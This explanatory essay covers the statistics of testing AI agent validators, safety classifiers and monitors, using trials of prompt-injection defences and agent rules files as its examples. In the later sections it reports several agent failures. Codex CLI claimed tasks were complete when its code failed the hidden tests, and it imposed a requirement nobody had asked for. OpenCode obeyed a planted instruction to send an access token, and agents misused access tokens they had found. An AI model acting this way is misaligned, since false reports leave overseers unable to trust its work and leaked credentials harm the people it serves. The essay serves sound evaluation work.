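Existing products record some of the necessary information. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code can log whether each tool call was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from a setting, a custom script or the user. The log distinguishes a user's one-time approval from a permanent one, and an identifier links each decision to the call's result.

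Claude Code creates a result entry in its logs only when a tool runs, so every result entry has the decision "accept". An analyst who counted only those entries would find an acceptance rate of 100%. By default, the logs also omit the text of prompts and the details of commands, both of which an analyst would need to judge whether the user had asked for an action. In Codex, log export is off unless someone enables it, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

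To make acceptance and rejection rates interpretable, a log should also include:

- The task and the attempt number, so that an analyst can connect a denial with the safer action that followed it. Actions that skipped review and runs with no proposal need their own entries.
- The check that rejected the proposal and its specific reason. Timeouts and unreadable answers should be separate from denials.
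- The versions of the model, validator, rules and sandbox settings. Without them, nobody can tell which change caused a rate to rise or fall.
- User overrides and interruptions. OpenAI tracks overrides of Auto-review. An override may indicate a false rejection, but the user may also have approved the action without much thought.
- Later outcomes, such as restored files, reversed changes and security incidents. Claude Code can log the identifier of each Git commit, which lets a company check whether someone later undid it. Some harm, such as a leaked password, may go unnoticed for months.

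Even when a log is complete, people need to check a random sample of the accepted proposals. Suppose a validator accepts 9,900 of 10,000 proposals. Reviewers examine all 100 rejected proposals and find that 60 were unsound and 40 were sound. They also examine 500 randomly chosen accepted proposals and find that five, or 1%, were unsound, which suggests that about 99 of the 9,900 were unsound.

| | Accepted (estimated) | Rejected | Total |
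|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,801 | 40 | 9,841 |
| Unsound | 99 | 60 | 159 |

The validator accepts 99% of proposals. Its false rejection rate is about 0.4% (40 of 9,841 sound proposals), but its false acceptance rate is about 62% (99 of 159 unsound proposals). Checking only the rejections would not have revealed the false acceptances. The 62% is a rough estimate because it depends on five unsound proposals in the sample, so a company would need a larger audit to measure it precisely. Reviewers can improve the estimate by examining a larger share of high-risk acceptances, such as deletions and uploads, as long as they correct for the extra sampling when they calculate the totals.

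## How far small trials support general conclusions

Five unsound proposals in a sample of 500 are compatible with a true share of about 0.3% to 2.3%. In the audit example above, that puts the validator's false acceptance rate between about 35% and 79%. Checking more proposals would narrow the range, but it would not show that the validator will do equally well next year, at another company or with a new model. Its performance in those settings depends on how closely they resemble the one in the trial.

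### How much a count can show

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is the most cautious of the common confidence intervals. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the true rate that would produce the observed count or a lower one only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the true rate that would produce the observed count or a higher one only 2.5% of the time.

In Koomullil's trial of action certificates, the validator wrongly blocked none of six permitted but destructive actions. The exact 95% interval for its false rejection rate still extends to 46%, because a validator with that rate would have a 2.5% chance of blocking none of six independent cases. Each of the validator's 13 blocks left a log entry that explained it, and the exact interval for that rate starts at 75%. Koomullil reports both intervals and treats the two results as checks on the equipment, not as estimates for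 a wider population.

The rule of three gives a quick upper limit when a trial has no failures. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which for large *n* gives p ≈ 3/n. The Wilson interval also works for other counts. For *k* failures in *n* trials, with z = 1.96, it is

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

The simpler textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this and is usually narrower than the exact interval, but for some failure rates it contains the true value slightly less than 95% of the time.

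| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 15 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 0.76% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% | 0.038% |

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, or about nine, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate reported for the first stage doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so the published rates may be averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the noise from verdicts that change between runs, but the test still contains only 52 different actions.

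The relevant sample size is the number of cases in which the error could occur. Suppose a company tries a validator on 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the validator blocks all ten. The exact upper limit on its false acceptance rate is still 31%, because only the ten dangerous actions could have been falsely accepted.

All these formulas also assume that the cases are a random sample of some population. Vyas and Mercangöz tested the ADMIT rules offline with an agent that made 20 prewritten bad proposals, and the rules blocked 12. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 20 is 39% to 78%, but a real agent's bad proposals might differ considerably from prewritten ones. Vyas and Mercangöz warn against treating the result as a statistical estimate.

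### Comparing two set-ups on the same faults

In the simulated chemical plant, ADMIT's rules (T0–T3) reduced stops with Llama 3.2 3B from 13 to 7 out of 20. If the two set-ups had faced separate random groups of 20 faults, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.11).

But both set-ups faced the same 20 scenarios, so the outcomes can be compared scenario by scenario. A scenario in which both set-ups stopped, or neither did, favors neither of them. Only the scenarios with different outcomes count. If the rules made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to favor either set-up, like a coin toss. A net improvement of six could arise in several ways:

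| Scenarios improved | Scenarios worsened | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

The first value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way.

Vyas and Mercangöz's account fits the first row best. In the four single-pump failures, the agent acted only with T0–T3. There were seven remaining stops, and most set-ups also failed in seven scenarios. If these were the same seven, and the unvalidated agent failed in them too, six scenarios improved and none got worse.

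Even so, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence, because this is the largest improvement among the 20 comparisons the experiment allows between a validator and no validator. A common correction for picking one result out of 20 would require a p-value below 0.0025. None of the other differences could reach 0.05. For example, the digital twin's reduction from nine stops to five with GPT-5 nano has a p-value of 0.125 if no scenario got worse, and a higher one otherwise.

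The scenarios also overlap. Vyas and Mercangöz built all 20 from ten basic faults, and five of them include the failure of the same pump, which returns liquid to the column. Starting a standby pump can help in at least eight scenarios, so the six improvements may largely reflect one ability counted several times. Llama ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, so rerunning the same scenarios would add little information, and testing new faults would add more.

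### Many results from a few cases

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against a Claude model in auto mode. The exact upper limit on the success rate would be 0.5% if the attempts were independent, but 5% if each scenario always gave the same result, because the test would then amount to only 72 cases. The actual limit is somewhere in between.

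A study of coding agents had a similar problem with related cases. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a 278-word file of rules, stored with a project's code, controls what agents do. The agents worked through small projects in three linked steps, and hidden tests checked their code. With the rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI added a requirement that was not in the tasks. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete although its code failed most of the hidden tests.

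Eleven of 36 steps is 31%, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 47%. But in each project the later steps built on the code from the first, and the 11 steps came from four of the 12 projects. Counting projects instead of steps gives 33%, with a wider interval of 14% to 61%.

A conclusion can also depend on whether related cases are counted as independent. Dhuri measured new warnings from automated code checkers per 100 added lines to examine whether agents followed the rules less closely as a task went on. The number rose by 2.18 between the first and third steps. Treating each agent's work on each project as independent gives an interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which suggests a real rise. Grouping all the agents' work by project gives an interval of −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero. Dhuri had chosen the second method before the study and therefore reported an inconclusive result.

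### Hypotheses revised after the results

Researchers often preregister their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting data so that they cannot choose a flattering claim afterwards. Koomullil preregistered hypotheses about a validator that blocks an AI's answer when the answer contradicts its sources. Most of them failed in the first version of the trial. By the third version, all six held, but Koomullil had rewritten three of them.

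One original hypothesis was that a simple comparison of text similarity would never catch more than 30% of contradictions, but it caught all of them at its strictest settings. The new hypothesis was that it could not catch them all without wrongly blocking more than 10% of good answers. That was true, since it wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of good answers whenever it caught every contradiction.

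Some of the changes corrected real mistakes. Another hypothesis had required the validator to lead by 60 percentage points at every setting, which is impossible where both methods catch everything. The first analysis had also counted it as an error when the validator blocked answers that said only "Insufficient information". Koomullil documents these changes openly. Still, earlier results provide little test of a hypothesis rewritten to fit them, so testing it properly requires new data.

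The validator originally compared each claim with one source passage at a time, so it often found no support for claims that combined facts from two passages. Comparing each claim with all the passages together reduced false rejections from 35.0% to 6.4% at the same threshold.

The final version caught all 264 contradictions, which puts the exact upper limit on its miss rate at 1.4%. But Koomullil's selection method probably made those cases easier. Koomullil used software to alter 300 answers to create contradictions, had three language models vote on whether each alteration had worked, and kept the 264 that won a majority. One of the voters, GPT-5, was also the model that the validator used to detect contradictions, so the vote could have removed some cases that the validator would have missed.

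A developer can also tune the validator on the same cases used to test it, as Anthropic did with its classifier's first stage and the 52 overreaching actions.

In the trial of action certificates, Koomullil cut the plan from 30 tasks to five to save money but kept the 95% target for the block rate. The validator missed the target, and Koomullil recorded a failure. Koomullil reported the more favorable count, which excludes actions that the rules permitted, separately as a diagnosis.

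### A study that gave no verdict

Dhuri was mainly interested in security boundaries. In one test, a web service refused an agent's request, but the project's documents described another route that would have worked and was marked "do not use". In the others, the agent could misuse an access token it had found, obey a planted instruction or install a suspicious package. For the three tests that used a web service, Dhuri also built a gate, a simple validator that blocked a fixed list of requests.

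The published plan required at least 20 runs in each condition before a hypothesis about these boundaries could receive a verdict. Four agents working on five projects each would have provided exactly 20, but Dhuri's prepaid credit for Google's Gemini CLI ran out, which left 15. All four boundary hypotheses therefore received "no verdict".

In the three web-service tests, a mistake in the script that launched the runs put the agents with the rules file and those with no file behind the gate every time. Dhuri could therefore count attempts to cross a boundary, which occurred in 2 of 45 runs with the rules file and 3 of 45 without, but could not learn how often agents would have crossed one if nothing had blocked them. This was a more serious problem than the shortage of data, because more runs of the same kind would not have fixed it.

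Even without the mistake, 15 runs per condition could not have shown that the file made no difference. If no agent crosses a boundary in either condition, the true rates could still differ by up to 20 percentage points. Dhuri's plan required the whole range of plausible differences to lie within ten points. For zero crossings, the upper Wilson limit is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), which falls below 10% only with 35 or more runs per condition.

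The study also checked whether the rules file reduced ordinary bugs. Automated checkers flagged 31 possible bugs, but all were false alarms, so every comparison between an agent with the file and the same agent without it was a tie at zero. Dhuri reported the result as inconclusive, because the agents had made no bugs of these kinds for the file to prevent. The interval of exactly zero to zero can look like a very precise finding of no effect, but resampling 56 ties always produces zero.

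### Eighty thousand messages from a few templates

A very large trial can still test a narrow range of cases. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tested a validator in enclawed-oss, a security-focused version of the open-source agent program OpenClaw. The test had 40,000 attacks and 40,000 harmless cases, divided among four categories such as prompt injections and leaked passwords. The validator blocked every attack and no harmless case. Each category had 10,000 harmless cases, so the Wilson upper limit on its false rejection rate is 0.038%. OpenClaw, which has no such validator, stopped none of the attacks.

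Software built the cases from templates that allowed hundreds of variants per category, and it designed each attack to trigger one of the validator's own checks. The result shows that the checks work as written. Metere accepts this and does not present the test as evidence about other attacks. Running a million cases from the same templates would lower the statistical limit without adding a new kind of attack.

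Metere asked ten language models to write attacks. In each category, only four to six of them supplied enough usable examples, and the validator blocked every example that was counted as an attack. But a separate program decided which messages to count, using a looser version of the validator's patterns, so a message that resembled none of those patterns would have been left out of the results. When Metere added six lines of patterns to the validator, it caught 14.6% more messages containing secrets, which suggests that the earlier version had let some through.

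Unrealistic conditions can also make a validator look worse than it is. A fuller version of the software included a monitor for unusual activity, which wrongly flagged between 85% and 100% of the harmless cases in each category. The test ran about 250 cases a second, far above the monitor's limit of 60 a minute. The false rejection rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how the monitor would perform in normal use, even though it was measured very precisely.

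### From one setting to the next

Results can differ sharply within one dataset. Another of Koomullil's certificates concerns the numerical representations that search systems use to compare texts. The certificate is useful only if changing a text's meaning moves its representation further than rewording it does. For 209 short questions, this held only 20% to 30% of the time, depending on the model that produced the representations. For 64 longer passages from the same collection, it held 98% to 100% of the time, with exact lower confidence limits of 92% and 94%. Testing only the passages would have given a narrow confidence interval but a badly wrong expectation for short questions.

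Results can also differ between models. Averaged over all four agents, Dhuri's rules file lowered the share of hidden tests passed by 7.7 percentage points. With Codex CLI excluded, the average drop was 1.3 points. The four-agent average describes none of the agents well, so it would be a poor guide to how the file would affect a fifth agent.

A product's model can change without its user noticing. Dhuri planned to test Codex CLI with gpt-5.6-sol, but the command did not name a model and the program used gpt-6.1-sol. A new model can also change how well the validator works. In Iyengar's study, the same tests missed a much larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to measure its validator's error rates again.

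Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, examine how well results transfer in a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Contestants could see their scores on public tasks, and the organizers then ranked the agents on hidden ones. For planning, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Teams that planned well on the public tasks therefore tended to do well on the hidden ones, but the average score was 11.3 points lower. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the ranking transferred.

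Patel and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of whether a ranking of agents transfers. The easiest holds back a random part of the existing tasks. Because these tasks come from the same source, a good result is only weak evidence that the ranking transfers, though a bad result is a serious warning. A harder test leaves out a whole type of equipment, for example by ranking agents on cooling systems and testing them on pumps. The hardest keeps the task the same but rewords the request, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details.

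The same approach would suit validators. A developer could tune one on file deletions and cloud storage, then measure its errors on database changes. Patel and colleagues think average scores are a poor guide to performance in real use, but they have not yet run the full set of tests and say the existing evidence is too limited to confirm this.

### Expanding in stages

When evidence is limited, an organization can relax supervision gradually. A clinic that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams might require a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they would check a weekly sample.

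If each patient receives one prescription and reviewers find no errors, the record shows only this much:

| Patients so far | Rule of three: errors could still be as common as | Chance of no case of a 1-in-1,000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

Even if the first stage produced no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which is one reason to start with acne creams instead of blood thinners. The order of the stages also makes sense, because a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient while the evidence is weakest.

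The weekly sample is instead meant to detect changes. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and found no errors for a year, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.3% for the error rate. But if the rate suddenly rose to 5%, a week's sample would still contain no errors 36% of the time. A clinic that wants to catch such a change within days needs a larger sample or another warning sign, such as patient complaints.

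These calculations include only the errors that reviewers notice. A physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may look less closely at the next ten, as the professional testers did with dangerous commands, and some side effects appear only after the review. The count should start again after a major change, such as a new model or an additional drug, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

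### Very high reliability

Testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft software. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

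They also showed how little a perfect record implies about the future for someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate. After a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about 50%. For separate cases, if every possible failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that *m* more cases succeed after *n* successes is

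(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

If we start by assuming that all error rates are equally likely, then after 100 error-free prescriptions, the chance that the next 400 are also error-free is 101 ÷ 501, or about 20%. That assumption is too pessimistic for a system that can choose only from a few familiar creams. But a more optimistic forecast has to rest on that kind of knowledge about the system, because the 100 prescriptions alone do not justify it.

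Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar systems and the quality of the development process, but concluded that it could not show that a system met such extreme requirements. Most uses of AI agents need far less reliability than an aircraft, but agents can act very often. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, an error that occurs once in a million actions will happen about once a day. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million independent actions without an error, and reviewers would have to be able to recognize the error if it occurred in any of them.

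### What small trials do well

A small trial can refute a general claim much more easily than it can establish one. In one of Dhuri's runs without the gate, the agent OpenCode noticed that a planted instruction asked it to send an access token to an extra address. It sent the token anyway and then described the problem in its report. That run refutes the claim that agents always refuse instructions they recognize as suspicious.

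Large effects can also be clear in small samples. With the rules file, the share of hidden tests that Codex CLI passed fell by 31.2 points over 12 projects, with an interval from 11.3 to 53.2 points. Dhuri had set five points as the largest acceptable loss. The whole interval is above that limit, so 12 projects were enough to show that the file reduced this agent's pass rate by more than the acceptable amount.

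Small trials also let researchers read each failure closely. Dhuri found that two of the file's rules conflicted. One required a special key for any request that a program might repeat, to prevent duplicate effects, and the other required the agent to implement exactly what was in the task. Codex CLI applied the first rule strictly, while the other three agents followed the task. The cause was clear from the agent's messages, and a developer can fix it by rewriting one line.

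A small trial can expose faults in its own procedure before they ruin a larger trial. Besides the mistake in the launch script, Dhuri found that the test software had left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four keys, but no agent used another company's key.

Small trials also suggest what to test next. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so once, and the gate blocked the attempt. Measured by whether the token reached the service, the outcome changed in the same direction in all five projects, but a paired test on five projects cannot give a p-value below 0.06. The result was also one of many that Dhuri examined. It gives Dhuri's planned follow-up a specific prediction to test on new projects, including runs without the gate.
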